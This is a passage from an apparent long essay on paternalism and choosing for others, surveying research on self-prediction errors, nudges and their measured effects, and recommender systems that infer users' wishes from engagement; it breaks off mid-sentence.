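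Feng and Lu (2026), in *Divergent directions of bias*, found evidence that younger and older people make these errors in opposite directions. They asked 34 students and 34 people over 65 in China to predict their reactions to scenes described in words, and showed them related pictures a week later. The students overestimated their good feelings, while the older people underestimated theirs. An outsider who corrected for the errors by assuming that everyone expects too much might have improved the students' forecasts but would have made the older people's worse. The groups were small, and a picture can differ from the scene someone imagined.

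### Mistakes about means and about ends

People make some of their clearest errors when predicting their own behavior. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, examined records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100, and they lost an average of about $600 over the course of their membership by not doing so.

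Members predicted that they would visit 9.5 times a month, but they went about 4.2 times. At 9.5 visits, an $80 fee comes to about $8.40 a visit, which is cheaper than the pass, so the contract was a sensible choice based on a wrong prediction of their own behavior. They also paid extra for a contract that they could cancel at any time, then let an average of 2.3 full months go by between their last visit and cancelling.

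DellaVigna and Malmendier consider explanations more flattering to members. Members who know they are lazy might sensibly choose a flat fee to commit themselves to going, because it makes each extra visit free. Pressure from sales staff, which resembles another of Hart's conditions, could explain why people signed and perhaps why they were slow to leave. Neither explains the forecast of 9.5 visits, and the first doesn't explain the months of paying for nothing.

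A later trial with 836 new gym members found the same overconfidence. According to Quartz's *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, they expected to go three times a week, but they went twice in the first week and were going about once a week after eight weeks. Offering some of them gift cards for nine visits in six weeks made no significant difference.

The members were wrong about means, and they could see this for themselves from a bank statement and an attendance record. The evidence does not suggest that they were wrong to want exercise. Errors about ends are harder to demonstrate because researchers need a standard for what is worth wanting, and people may reject that standard.

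Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy or a procedure to break up kidney stones. The pain patients later remembered depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes. The length of the procedure hardly mattered, although colonoscopies ranged from 4 minutes to over an hour.

In a later trial with Joel Katz, they randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to a normal procedure or a slightly longer one. At the end of the longer procedure, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered the whole experience as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy.

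Suppose the normal procedure involves pain rated 4 for 20 minutes and the longer one adds 3 minutes rated 1, so the totals are 80 and 83. A hedonist who adds up pain minute by minute must say that a patient who prefers the longer procedure is mistaken. But a bad memory may trouble someone for years, and a patient who avoids the next examination may die of a cancer that doctors could have caught. Counting those effects, the longer procedure may well be better for the patient. The measurements show that memory is a poor record of pain, but they can't show that people should choose the procedure with the lower total.

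In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested whether people choose what they think will make them happier. One scenario compared a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours' sleep with a job paying $140,000 that had longer hours and left time for six. People said which job they thought would make them happier and which they would take. Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched about 83 per cent of the time. When they differed, people often gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or social status.

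The choices were hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the forecasts of happiness were right. But the disagreements between choices and forecasts are not obviously mistakes. A woman who expects a demanding job to make her less happy, but takes it to pay for her children's education, resembles Sen's nurse, who gave to the strike fund out of duty. She is not sacrificing her interests if they include more than her own happiness, though an observer who measured only happiness would conclude that she judges them poorly.

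### How well do outsiders know what people want?

Relatives often have to decide for patients who are too ill to speak, so medical researchers have tested them more thoroughly than most outsiders. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, mostly close family. Patients said whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates did no better when patients had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment wishes with them.

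This is a poor result for people who mostly knew and cared about the patient. But the studies take the patient's own answer as correct, so the patient scores 100 per cent by definition. They test whether relatives know what patients want, not whether what patients want is good for them. A relative who predicts "no" where the patient says "yes" could in principle be the better judge of the patient's interests.

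How much this matters depends on which decisions the patient and the relative disagree about. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no treatment decisions, the patient's wish would serve the patient's interests 80 times, and the relative's choice matches that wish 68 times. If the 32 disagreements are unrelated to the patient's mistakes, about a fifth of them, or 6, will fall on cases where the patient was wrong, and the relative will be right in roughly 61 cases. If the relative instead disagrees in all 20 cases where the patient was wrong and in only 12 where the patient was right, the relative will be right in 88.

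Paternalists need evidence, like the 88 figure, that outsiders depart from people's wishes mainly where those wishes are mistaken, and not wherever the outsiders have different tastes.

In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) tested how well people choose for others by asking Yale students what they would have been willing to pay for the presents they had received, leaving sentimental value aside. He estimated that between a tenth and a third of what the givers spent was wasted. Friends and partners chose better than grandparents, aunts and uncles, as one would expect if knowing a person's tastes matters. Other economists disputed the estimate. Solnick and Hemenway, for example, reported a survey in which people valued their presents at more than the purchase price.

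In *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?* (2005), Waldfogel asked people to value both things they had bought for themselves and things others had given them. Per dollar spent, they valued their own purchases 10 to 18 per cent more. This is one of the few results that measure people's own choices and the choices others make for them on the same scale, and it favours Mill. Because the recipients did the valuing, the comparison would miss any merits of a gift that they never came to see, though this seems a small problem for gifts such as socks and books.

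### Do people who intervene impose their own tastes?

Mill predicted that people who interfere in others' lives go by their own preferences. Economists can now test this by giving some people power over other people's choices. They call the person with the power a choice architect and the person affected a chooser.

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels let choice architects decide which options to offer a stranger choosing between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Many removed the impatient options, believing this helped the stranger. They did so even when every payment lay in the future, so the lure of immediate money couldn't explain an impatient choice. They seemed to want other people to live up to the standards they aspired to themselves. The options they removed were not mainly the ones that tempted them personally.

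Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tests Mill's bridge example more directly. The example implies that someone who follows Mill should interfere less with people who know what they are doing. When they do interfere, they should follow the other person's informed preference and ignore their own.

Grossmann's model shows why the first prediction can come true for the wrong reason. A choice architect gives some weight, φ, to her own preference between two options and the remaining weight, 1 − φ, to the chooser's. Mill requires φ to be zero. Suppose a safe payment would suit 60 of 100 choosers better, a lottery would suit the other 40 better, and the architect herself prefers the safe payment. Suppose also that the choosers know nothing about the odds, and 15 people in each group pick the wrong option. Then 70 people get the option that suits them if they choose freely, but only 60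 do if the architect imposes the safe payment.

An architect with φ at zero leaves the choosers free. One with φ at 0.3 scores freedom at 67 and the safe payment at 72, so she imposes the payment. If the choosers learn the odds and stop making mistakes, her score for freedom rises to 88, and she leaves them free. She has respected their knowledge, but she was never acting purely for their benefit, because their mistakes had lowered the score for freedom enough for her own preference to decide the outcome.

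In Grossmann's main experiment, 600 students in Germany and the Netherlands could overrule a stranger's choice between a safe payment and a lottery, with no money of their own at stake. When the stranger knew nothing about the odds, 22 per cent intervened, compared with about 8 per cent when the stranger was fully informed. In an earlier experiment with 300 students, they intervened less often the more lottery draws the stranger had seen. So people treat a person's knowledge as a reason not to interfere, much as Mill thought they should.

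Those who intervened did less well by his other standard. Students who preferred the safe payment themselves were about 26 percentage points more likely to impose it, even after Grossmann allowed for what they thought most informed people would want. In another part of the experiment, he told them what the particular chooser would pick with full information. This influenced them, but he could not show that it influenced them more than their own preference did.

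Interveners also leaned towards safety. They imposed the safe payment in about 80 per cent of cases where both they and the chooser preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52 per cent of cases where both preferred that, so nearly half of those choosers got an option that neither person wanted. Grossmann suggests that people feel more comfortable imposing something the chooser can't regret. A doctor or an official who fears blame might well do the same.

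The experiment is a limited guide to real paternalism. The interveners were students with no expertise, choosing between a payment and a bet. Most of them left the chooser alone even when the chooser knew nothing, so the finding about projection applies only to a minority. That minority may be the more relevant group if people who like to intervene are more likely to seek jobs that let them. Grossmann also reports an experiment by Buckle and Luhan in which financial advisers who knew their clients' attitudes to risk were still influenced by their own.

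Grossmann describes an American study by Bartling and colleagues in which few people restricted a stranger's choice but many gave the stranger information. In his own experiment, too, only a minority of students withheld information, and those students were more likely to intervene.

### When outsiders know more

Outsiders do better when the question is about behaviour. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, had students wear a small recorder that sampled the sounds of their daily lives for four days. The students and people close to them had estimated how often the students did things such as talking or watching television. On average, the friends and relatives were as accurate as the students, and each side noticed things that the other missed. Mill may still be right that people have far better means of knowing their own feelings, but they seem to have no such advantage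 in knowing their own habits.

Other people's experience can also help people predict their own feelings. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed meeting him. The second group predicted their enjoyment more accurately, although the woman who wrote the report was a stranger who knew nothing about them. This supports advice more than control, since the women could read the report and still decide for themselves.

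The gyms are a difficult case for Mill because the club, with years of attendance records, was best placed to predict how often a new member would come. It could have told each applicant that people on the monthly contract come about four times a month, which would have been closer than the member's own forecast of 9.5. But the club made more money from a member who paid $80 and stayed at home than from one who bought a ten-visit pass, so it had little reason to share what it knew.

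## Public policy for people who choose imperfectly, 2003 to now

In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and employers should use findings about people's mistakes to help them choose better. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, they imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could choose the order she thinks best for the customers, choose at random, or try to make the customers as obese as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two.

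In a longer paper of the same year, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Thaler and Sunstein argue that it is often impossible to give customers what they would choose on their own, as an opponent of paternalism might recommend, because people's preferences are ill-formed and any starting point will influence them. They conclude that some form of paternalism is unavoidable in such cases.

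This conclusion is too strong. The director cannot avoid influencing her customers, but she is a paternalist only if she does it for their own good. She might instead put the most profitable food in front, or the food that will spoil first. Still, if every layout affects her customers' health, she has no obvious reason to ignore that when choosing one. The argument shows that no layout is neutral, but it gives a government no reason to take the decision away from her.

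Thaler and Sunstein developed the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others or making them difficult or expensive to choose. Examples include reminders, warnings and defaults, which are the options people get if they do nothing. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein calls nudges "soft" paternalism because people can easily resist them, and he would call a prison sentence for not wearing a seat belt "hard". Mabsout (2021) points out in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist* that philosophers since Feinberg have used the same words to distinguish cases by whether the person's choice was voluntary. A default can therefore be soft in Sunstein's sense while steering someone who has already made a careful and informed choice.

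Mabsout argues that Mill would have accepted many nudges. This seems right for warnings, which resemble Mill's poison labels. Defaults are harder to reconcile with Mill's view that people develop by choosing, since a default works best on people who don't choose. Mabsout replies that people with too many decisions may want to delegate some of them.

### Which self does the judging?

Suppose that in January Nadia wants to save $300 of her June pay, but in June she wants to spend it on a holiday. Her employer can transfer the money to savings by default, and she can cancel the transfer with one click. Would the default make her better off, as judged by herself?

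Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says the test is easy to apply when people have a clear goal beforehand. In his example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him. Sunstein compares such help to a satellite navigation device, which can find a better route than the driver but leaves the choice of destination to the driver. If Nadia still wants to save in June but has forgotten to arrange it, the default helps her in the same way.

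Sunstein also thinks the test works for people who know they lack self-control. He describes such a person as having two parts, a planner with views about which desires to act on and a doer with the desires. Nadia would then be a planner in January and a doer in June, and the default would strengthen the planner. But this is right only if Nadia regards the holiday as a lapse. If she thinks in June that she was being joyless in January, she has changed her mind, and calling the January Nadia "the planner" merely favors her earlier view.

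The test is less useful when the nudge shapes what people want. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and does not want to switch, but she would have liked an expensive plan with better cover just as much if her employer had enrolled her in that instead. Sunstein accepts that the employer cannot use her judgment to choose between the plans, and says it has to consider directly which is better for her welfare. The test still rules out any plan that she would dislike once she had it.

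The economist Robert Sugden replies that even this assumes too much, because people's judgments can go on changing after the nudge. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses the benefits. Sugden supposes that Thomas then reads a website that stresses the risks, just before surgery, and wishes he had refused. Because Thomas's judgment depends on how the choice is presented, the doctor cannot use it to decide how to present the choice.

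Sugden accepts that the test works for people who admit to a lack of self-control, but doubts that there are many of them. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had a self-control issue, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden objects that almost anyone could say yes to this, especially after being told, as these people were, that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather count how many people use devices that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked them out for a fixed period, and users locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

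That is about one account in 900, or nearly 6 per cent of accounts over a year if nobody used the button twice. But someone with little self-control may also fail to press the button, so Sugden's measure probably gives a figure that is too low, while Sunstein's gives one that is too high.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives economists a way to assess a person's welfare without deciding which of their selves is the real one. It separates the options from the conditions under which someone chooses, such as the date, the default or the wording. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

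Suppose Nadia can put her $300 into an account paying 4 per cent, put it into an otherwise identical account paying 1 per cent, or spend it on the holiday.

| Options offered | Choice in January | Choice in June |
|---|---|---|
| 4% account or 1% account | 4% account | 4% account |
| 4% account or holiday | 4% account | Holiday |
| 1% account or holiday | 1% account | Holiday |
| All three | 4% account | Holiday |

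Nadia never takes the 1 per cent account when she could have the 4 per cent one, so the 4 per cent account ranks higher. The method can't rank the holiday against either account, because her choices between them conflict. An employer who follows the method can replace the worse account with the better one, but can't tell from it whether to nudge her away from the holiday.

Bernheim and Rangel then let the analyst discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose that in June Nadia believes she cannot withdraw the savings until she retires, when she can withdraw them at any time. The analyst drops her June choices and keeps those from January, so the 4 per cent account now ranks above the holiday. But if someone corrects her belief in June and she still picks the holiday, that choice counts and again conflicts with her January choices.

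The analyst may not discard Nadia's June choices just because the holiday tempts her in June. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the January choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the June choice because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Asking Nadia in January which choice should count doesn't help, because her answer would be another choice made well before the holiday.

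The method is less neutral when the evidence of misunderstanding comes from neuroscience. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters things associated with the drug, so they would discard choices the user makes around those things. This may be right for addiction, but an analyst who treated every strong desire as a faulty forecast would also discard Nadia's June choices.

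### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that most work of this kind relies on an unsupported picture of the mind. *Nudge* describes bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. To find out what is good for someone, the planner has to purify their preferences by removing the effects of those limits. Infante and colleagues say this treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

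An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty. Students who already had a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe but has perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows what cake does to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't settle how much health is worth giving up for pleasure, he can follow his inclination, as Joe does, and take whichever is more prominent. His choice then still depends on the display, even though he has made no error in reasoning. Perfecting Joe's reasoning therefore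 need not reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

Defenders reply that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Thoma (2020) defends Bernheim and Rangel's method and suggests treating purified preferences as those a person would reach by reasoning well from their present interests. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on a hidden process of reasoning. These replies remove the inner agent but don't solve Joe's problem, because he could become consistent either by always taking cake or by always taking fruit. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct many preferences only when they face a choice, and defends a different standard for judging whether they choose badly.

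In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden says that Sunstein's answer amounts to saying that the mistakes are too obvious to need a definition. This frustrates Sugden, but it is a fair answer in some cases. Infante and colleagues concede that a household makes a mistake when it buys identical electricity from a more expensive supplier. The employees over 59½ who passed up their employer's pension contributions made much the same mistake, but Nadia's choice between saving and a holiday is more like Joe's.

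Sugden also criticises how Bernheim and his co-workers detect misunderstanding. They asked people to value the same investment described in two ways, by its rate of return and by its final payout. For example, one description might say that $100 grows at 6 per cent a year for 12 years, and the other that it becomes about $201. If someone who doesn't understand compound interest values the two descriptions differently, the researchers treat the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and that neither is more correct.

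Bernheim's side seems stronger here. A person can picture what $201 will buy, but someone who can't calculate compound interest can't tell from the rate how much they will get. But Sugden is right that how much someone wants $201 in twelve years may also depend on how the question is asked. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden at length and argues that Sugden's alternative also has limitations.

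### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden proposes asking whether people have more opportunities instead of whether they get what they would ideally prefer. He compares this to choosing a pension at thirty, when a larger pension is better for you even if you don't know whether you will spend it on a cruise, care or a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without judging what matters in your life. Sugden thinks economists can likewise advise citizens to want a wide range of options, however much their preferences change.

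Sugden accepts that regulators may correct mistakes that people admit to making. Most people would probably agree that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could approve of a regulator who makes insurers display the important clauses. Sunstein supports minimum fuel-economy standards because he thinks car buyers pay too little attention to running costs. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves think so, and says that unless they do, his kind of argument cannot be used to justify the standards.

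Sugden's approach avoids having to choose between Nadia's conflicting preferences, but it gives her employer no basis for setting a default, because transferring $300 unless she cancels and transferring nothing unless she asks give her the same options. It is also hard to apply to people who want fewer options. If Nadia wants an account she can't withdraw from until December, letting her choose it in January leaves her with fewer options in June. Sugden concedes that he has said relatively little about people who want to restrict themselves.

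### When a nudge is too weak

Conly thinks nudges leave too many people with the results of their mistakes. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory saving and limit how much people can borrow. She points out that about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she wrote in 2013, despite decades of warnings and high prices, and thinks most of them wish they didn't.

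Conly's main comparison is with someone who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would pull his arm away if he wouldn't listen, and she thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same. But most smokers, unlike the man with the antifreeze, get what they want, so Conly has to show that smoking keeps them from something they want more. That is plausible for smokers who have tried to quit but not for the rest.

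She looks for a line between permissible and impermissible paternalism and finds none. A tax high enough to stop people smoking, for example, has much the same effect as a ban. She concludes that the only test is whether a law does more good than harm, including the harm of feeling controlled. Suppose a ban does 10 units of good for each of 70 reluctant smokers and 15 units of harm to each of 30 contented smokers, and enforcing it does another 200 units of harm. The ban then does 50 units of net good. If it instead does 20 units of harm to each contented smoker, it does 100 units of net harm. The decision can therefore depend on how much contented smokers enjoy smoking, and lawmakers who have never liked cigarettes may underestimate that.

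Conly says that her argument gives no group a claim to rule over others, because everybody shares the same weaknesses in reasoning. She wants a democratic government to pass the laws, but her premise implies that legislators are biased too. Her best defence is that they vote on tobacco when most of them aren't craving a cigarette, much as Nadia plans her June saving in January. That protects them from the smoker's temptation, but not from overconfidence or panic about a recent scandal.

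Economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have pressed this objection since 2009, most fully in their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They argue that planners share people's biases and lack the knowledge needed to correct them. A planner would have to know what people really want, how large each bias is, how the biases interact, what people already do to compensate, and how much this varies from person to person.

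Suppose Nadia ought to save 8 per cent of her income. She puts only 5 per cent into her pension, but she knows her weakness and has arranged for another 3 per cent to go towards overpaying her mortgage. An official who sees only the pension raises the default to 8 per cent. If Nadia doesn't notice, she now saves 11 per cent and may have to borrow on a credit card.

Thaler and Sunstein can reply that somebody has to choose a default, and that a default of zero also relies on a guess about people's interests. This is a good reply, and it shows that a planner's ignorance is no reason to choose zero. They can add that Nadia is free to opt out. This is weaker, because defaults work largely through inertia, which keeps Nadia in a bad plan just as it keeps a forgetful saver in a good one.

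To reduce the planner's guesswork, Sunstein suggests finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively, and making that the default. He has called a version of this approach Hayekian, after F. A. Hayek. Sugden, in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics*, objects that it still assumes hidden preferences that nobody can recover by empirical methods. Sunstein replies that the Hayekian view he sketched in 2021 is not his own. The method seems a better way to choose a default than relying on an official's opinion, provided the informed people resemble everybody else. If they are mostly richer, the saving rate they choose may be too high for the others.

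Friedman suggests in *Libertarian Paternalism* that employees follow a default because they take it as advice from an employer who has tried to choose what suits them. If so, defaults may stop working once people learn that the government sets those defaults to change their behavior.

### What nudges achieve

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates of the effects of nudges, from 212 publications, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, there is about a 62 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who was nudged would do more of the intended behaviour than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. If the nudge had no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

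Published studies may overstate how well nudges work. If a hundred teams test a useless nudge, a few will find an effect by chance, and those teams are the most likely to publish. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, tried to correct for this using the same data. They applied the correction twice, once to all the estimates and once to only the most precise estimate from each study.

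| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all estimates | Corrected, most precise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rearranging options, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Helping people follow through, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With an effect size of 0.04, the figure of 62 per cent falls to 51. The result for rearranging options is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, so defaults may well work even if leaflets don't. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied between studies, so some nudges could work even if the average effect is zero. The blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions at all.

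Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the average near zero depends on the assumption, in Maier and colleagues' models, that true effects lie symmetrically around their average. Since 91 per cent of the estimates are positive, this assumption implies that many nudges backfired and that researchers never published the results. If instead most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, the average is above zero. The data alone cannot show which account is right. Replication Index puts the average among positive results at 0.37 (range 0.14 to 0.60) and expects about 72 per cent of the statistically significant ones to hold up in exact repetitions.

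This is a good reason to doubt that nudges do nothing. It is less useful to an official with a new idea, who cannot know beforehand whether the idea will work. An official would do better to copy a default that has worked in a similar place than to rely on an average.

More recent evidence on environmental nudges is discouraging. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to change behaviour such as energy use and recycling without paying people. After correction, they put the probability that the average effect is zero at 98 per cent. When they left out the corrections that treat large effects in small studies as suspect, the evidence no longer favoured either a zero or a nonzero average effect. Because these interventions aim mainly to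 benefit other people, the results are relevant to whether nudges work but have little bearing on paternalism.

All these averages measure changes in behaviour, which may not be benefits. The largest effect in the data of Mertens and colleagues comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days, and its customers ate more on those days. The study counts as a success because people did what the researchers predicted, even though few of the customers would have asked for help to eat more.

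Automatic pension enrolment is the best-known success. *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, an early post about *Nudge* on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, reported large changes in saving rates and said that most workers were satisfied. But *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, examined nine American company plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income in the long run, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Many employees withdraw the money when they leave their jobs.

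Even that figure measures saving, not how much better off people are. Saving an extra $300 helps someone who would have wasted the money and hurts someone who needed it for rent. The workers' satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit, because people like Mary would be satisfied with a different default too.

Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler came closer to measuring benefit in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019). They studied reports that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours', and asked households how much they would pay to keep receiving them. Some wanted the free reports to stop. Allcott and Kessler concluded that the reports did some good overall, but much less than the energy savings alone suggested.

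## Systems that infer wishes from behaviour, 2000 to now

Allcott and Kessler could ask households what an energy report was worth to them, but a social media company can't ask its users about every post, since they may scroll past dozens in one sitting. It relies mostly on software that records what each person clicks, watches and shares, and uses that record to decide what to show them next. Economists had long inferred preferences from purchases in the same way, but a customer may visit a shop once a week, while an app can record a person's reaction to something new every few seconds.

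A recommender system is software that selects what each user sees. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter's recommender system worked in April 2023. For each tweet, it estimated how likely a particular user was to do each of ten things, such as retweet it, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

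Suppose such a system ranks three videos by how many minutes of each it predicts the phone user will watch. The figures are invented.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two politicians shouting | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| A lecture on sleep | 5% | 20 | 1.0 |
| A friend cooking | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |

The system puts a video of a shouting match at the top of the user's feed. If the user watches it, the system raises its estimates for similar videos and shows more of them the next day, without anyone having asked whether the user was glad to have watched.

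Inferring wishes from behaviour is defensible because people usually spend time on things they like, and they know what those things are better than an engineer does. Mill reasoned similarly about voluntary choices, but he trusted them most when people could notice how a choice had turned out and change course. Someone scrolling through an endless feed may do neither.

### When more use means less benefit

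Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues model a company in the host's position. They assume it wants only to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong in the model comes from misreading users rather than greed.

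Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. When a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only its benefit as the user's benefit. The result depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
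- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The user then keeps scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, gaining nothing and losing *W* on each. The expected benefit of a visit is therefore (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). The user stays away if this is negative.

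The table uses *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, so interest lasts for ten posts on average and brings a gain of 10. It shows what happens as the company makes its posts harder to resist.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Visits nearly double in length while the benefit falls by nine tenths. The company can measure only the length, so it sees steady improvement until the user suddenly deletes the app. Now suppose the company instead finds posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, with *p* at 0 and *q* at about 0.947. A visit again lasts 19 posts, but the benefit is 19. A company that knows only how long people stay can't distinguish these two cases, and neither could a charity that wrote a browser add-on to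 improve the feed.

Removing everything tempting would also be a mistake, because tempting posts are sometimes better. If *v* rises from 2 to 2.4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the user's benefit peaks at 11, when *p* is 0.5.

The model assumes that the reflective self is the real user, which favours its conclusion. Schelling shared that inclination but distrusted it. The model also assumes that the reflective self forecasts its visits correctly, which softens the conclusion because nobody in the model opens an app that is bad for them on average. Real users may be less accurate. Someone who believes that *p* is 0.8 when it is 0.95 will open the app expecting to gain 6 and will lose 9.

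### What users say about what they see

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

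Overall, participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site when it ranked their tweets. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences. This seems right for political tweets but too broad for tweets in general, where the ranking did at least as well as a plain list of recent tweets, though one would expect a system with that much data to do much better.

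They then put together an alternative selection for each participant, made up of the ten tweets the participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other side and there was less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Mill thought people needed to hear opposing opinions from those who held them, so he might have called this stated preference a mistake. The pool was small, though, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of it, so participants may have had few polite tweets from opponents to choose from.

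In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the participants built a feed for an imaginary person, it had more reliable posts than a feed designed for engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The study included only people with this gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. Choosing for an imaginary person is also an odd way to test what people want for themselves. In the experiments on payments to strangers, people who chose for others held them to standards they only aspired to themselves, and these participants may have done the same.

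### Paying people to stay away

If people scroll for longer than is good for them, they should feel better when they stop. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow have tested this several times with colleagues. In an experiment they published in 2020, people who left Facebook for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than people who stayed.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger test with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, just before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay away for six weeks and the others $25 to stay away for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result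 could easily be chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

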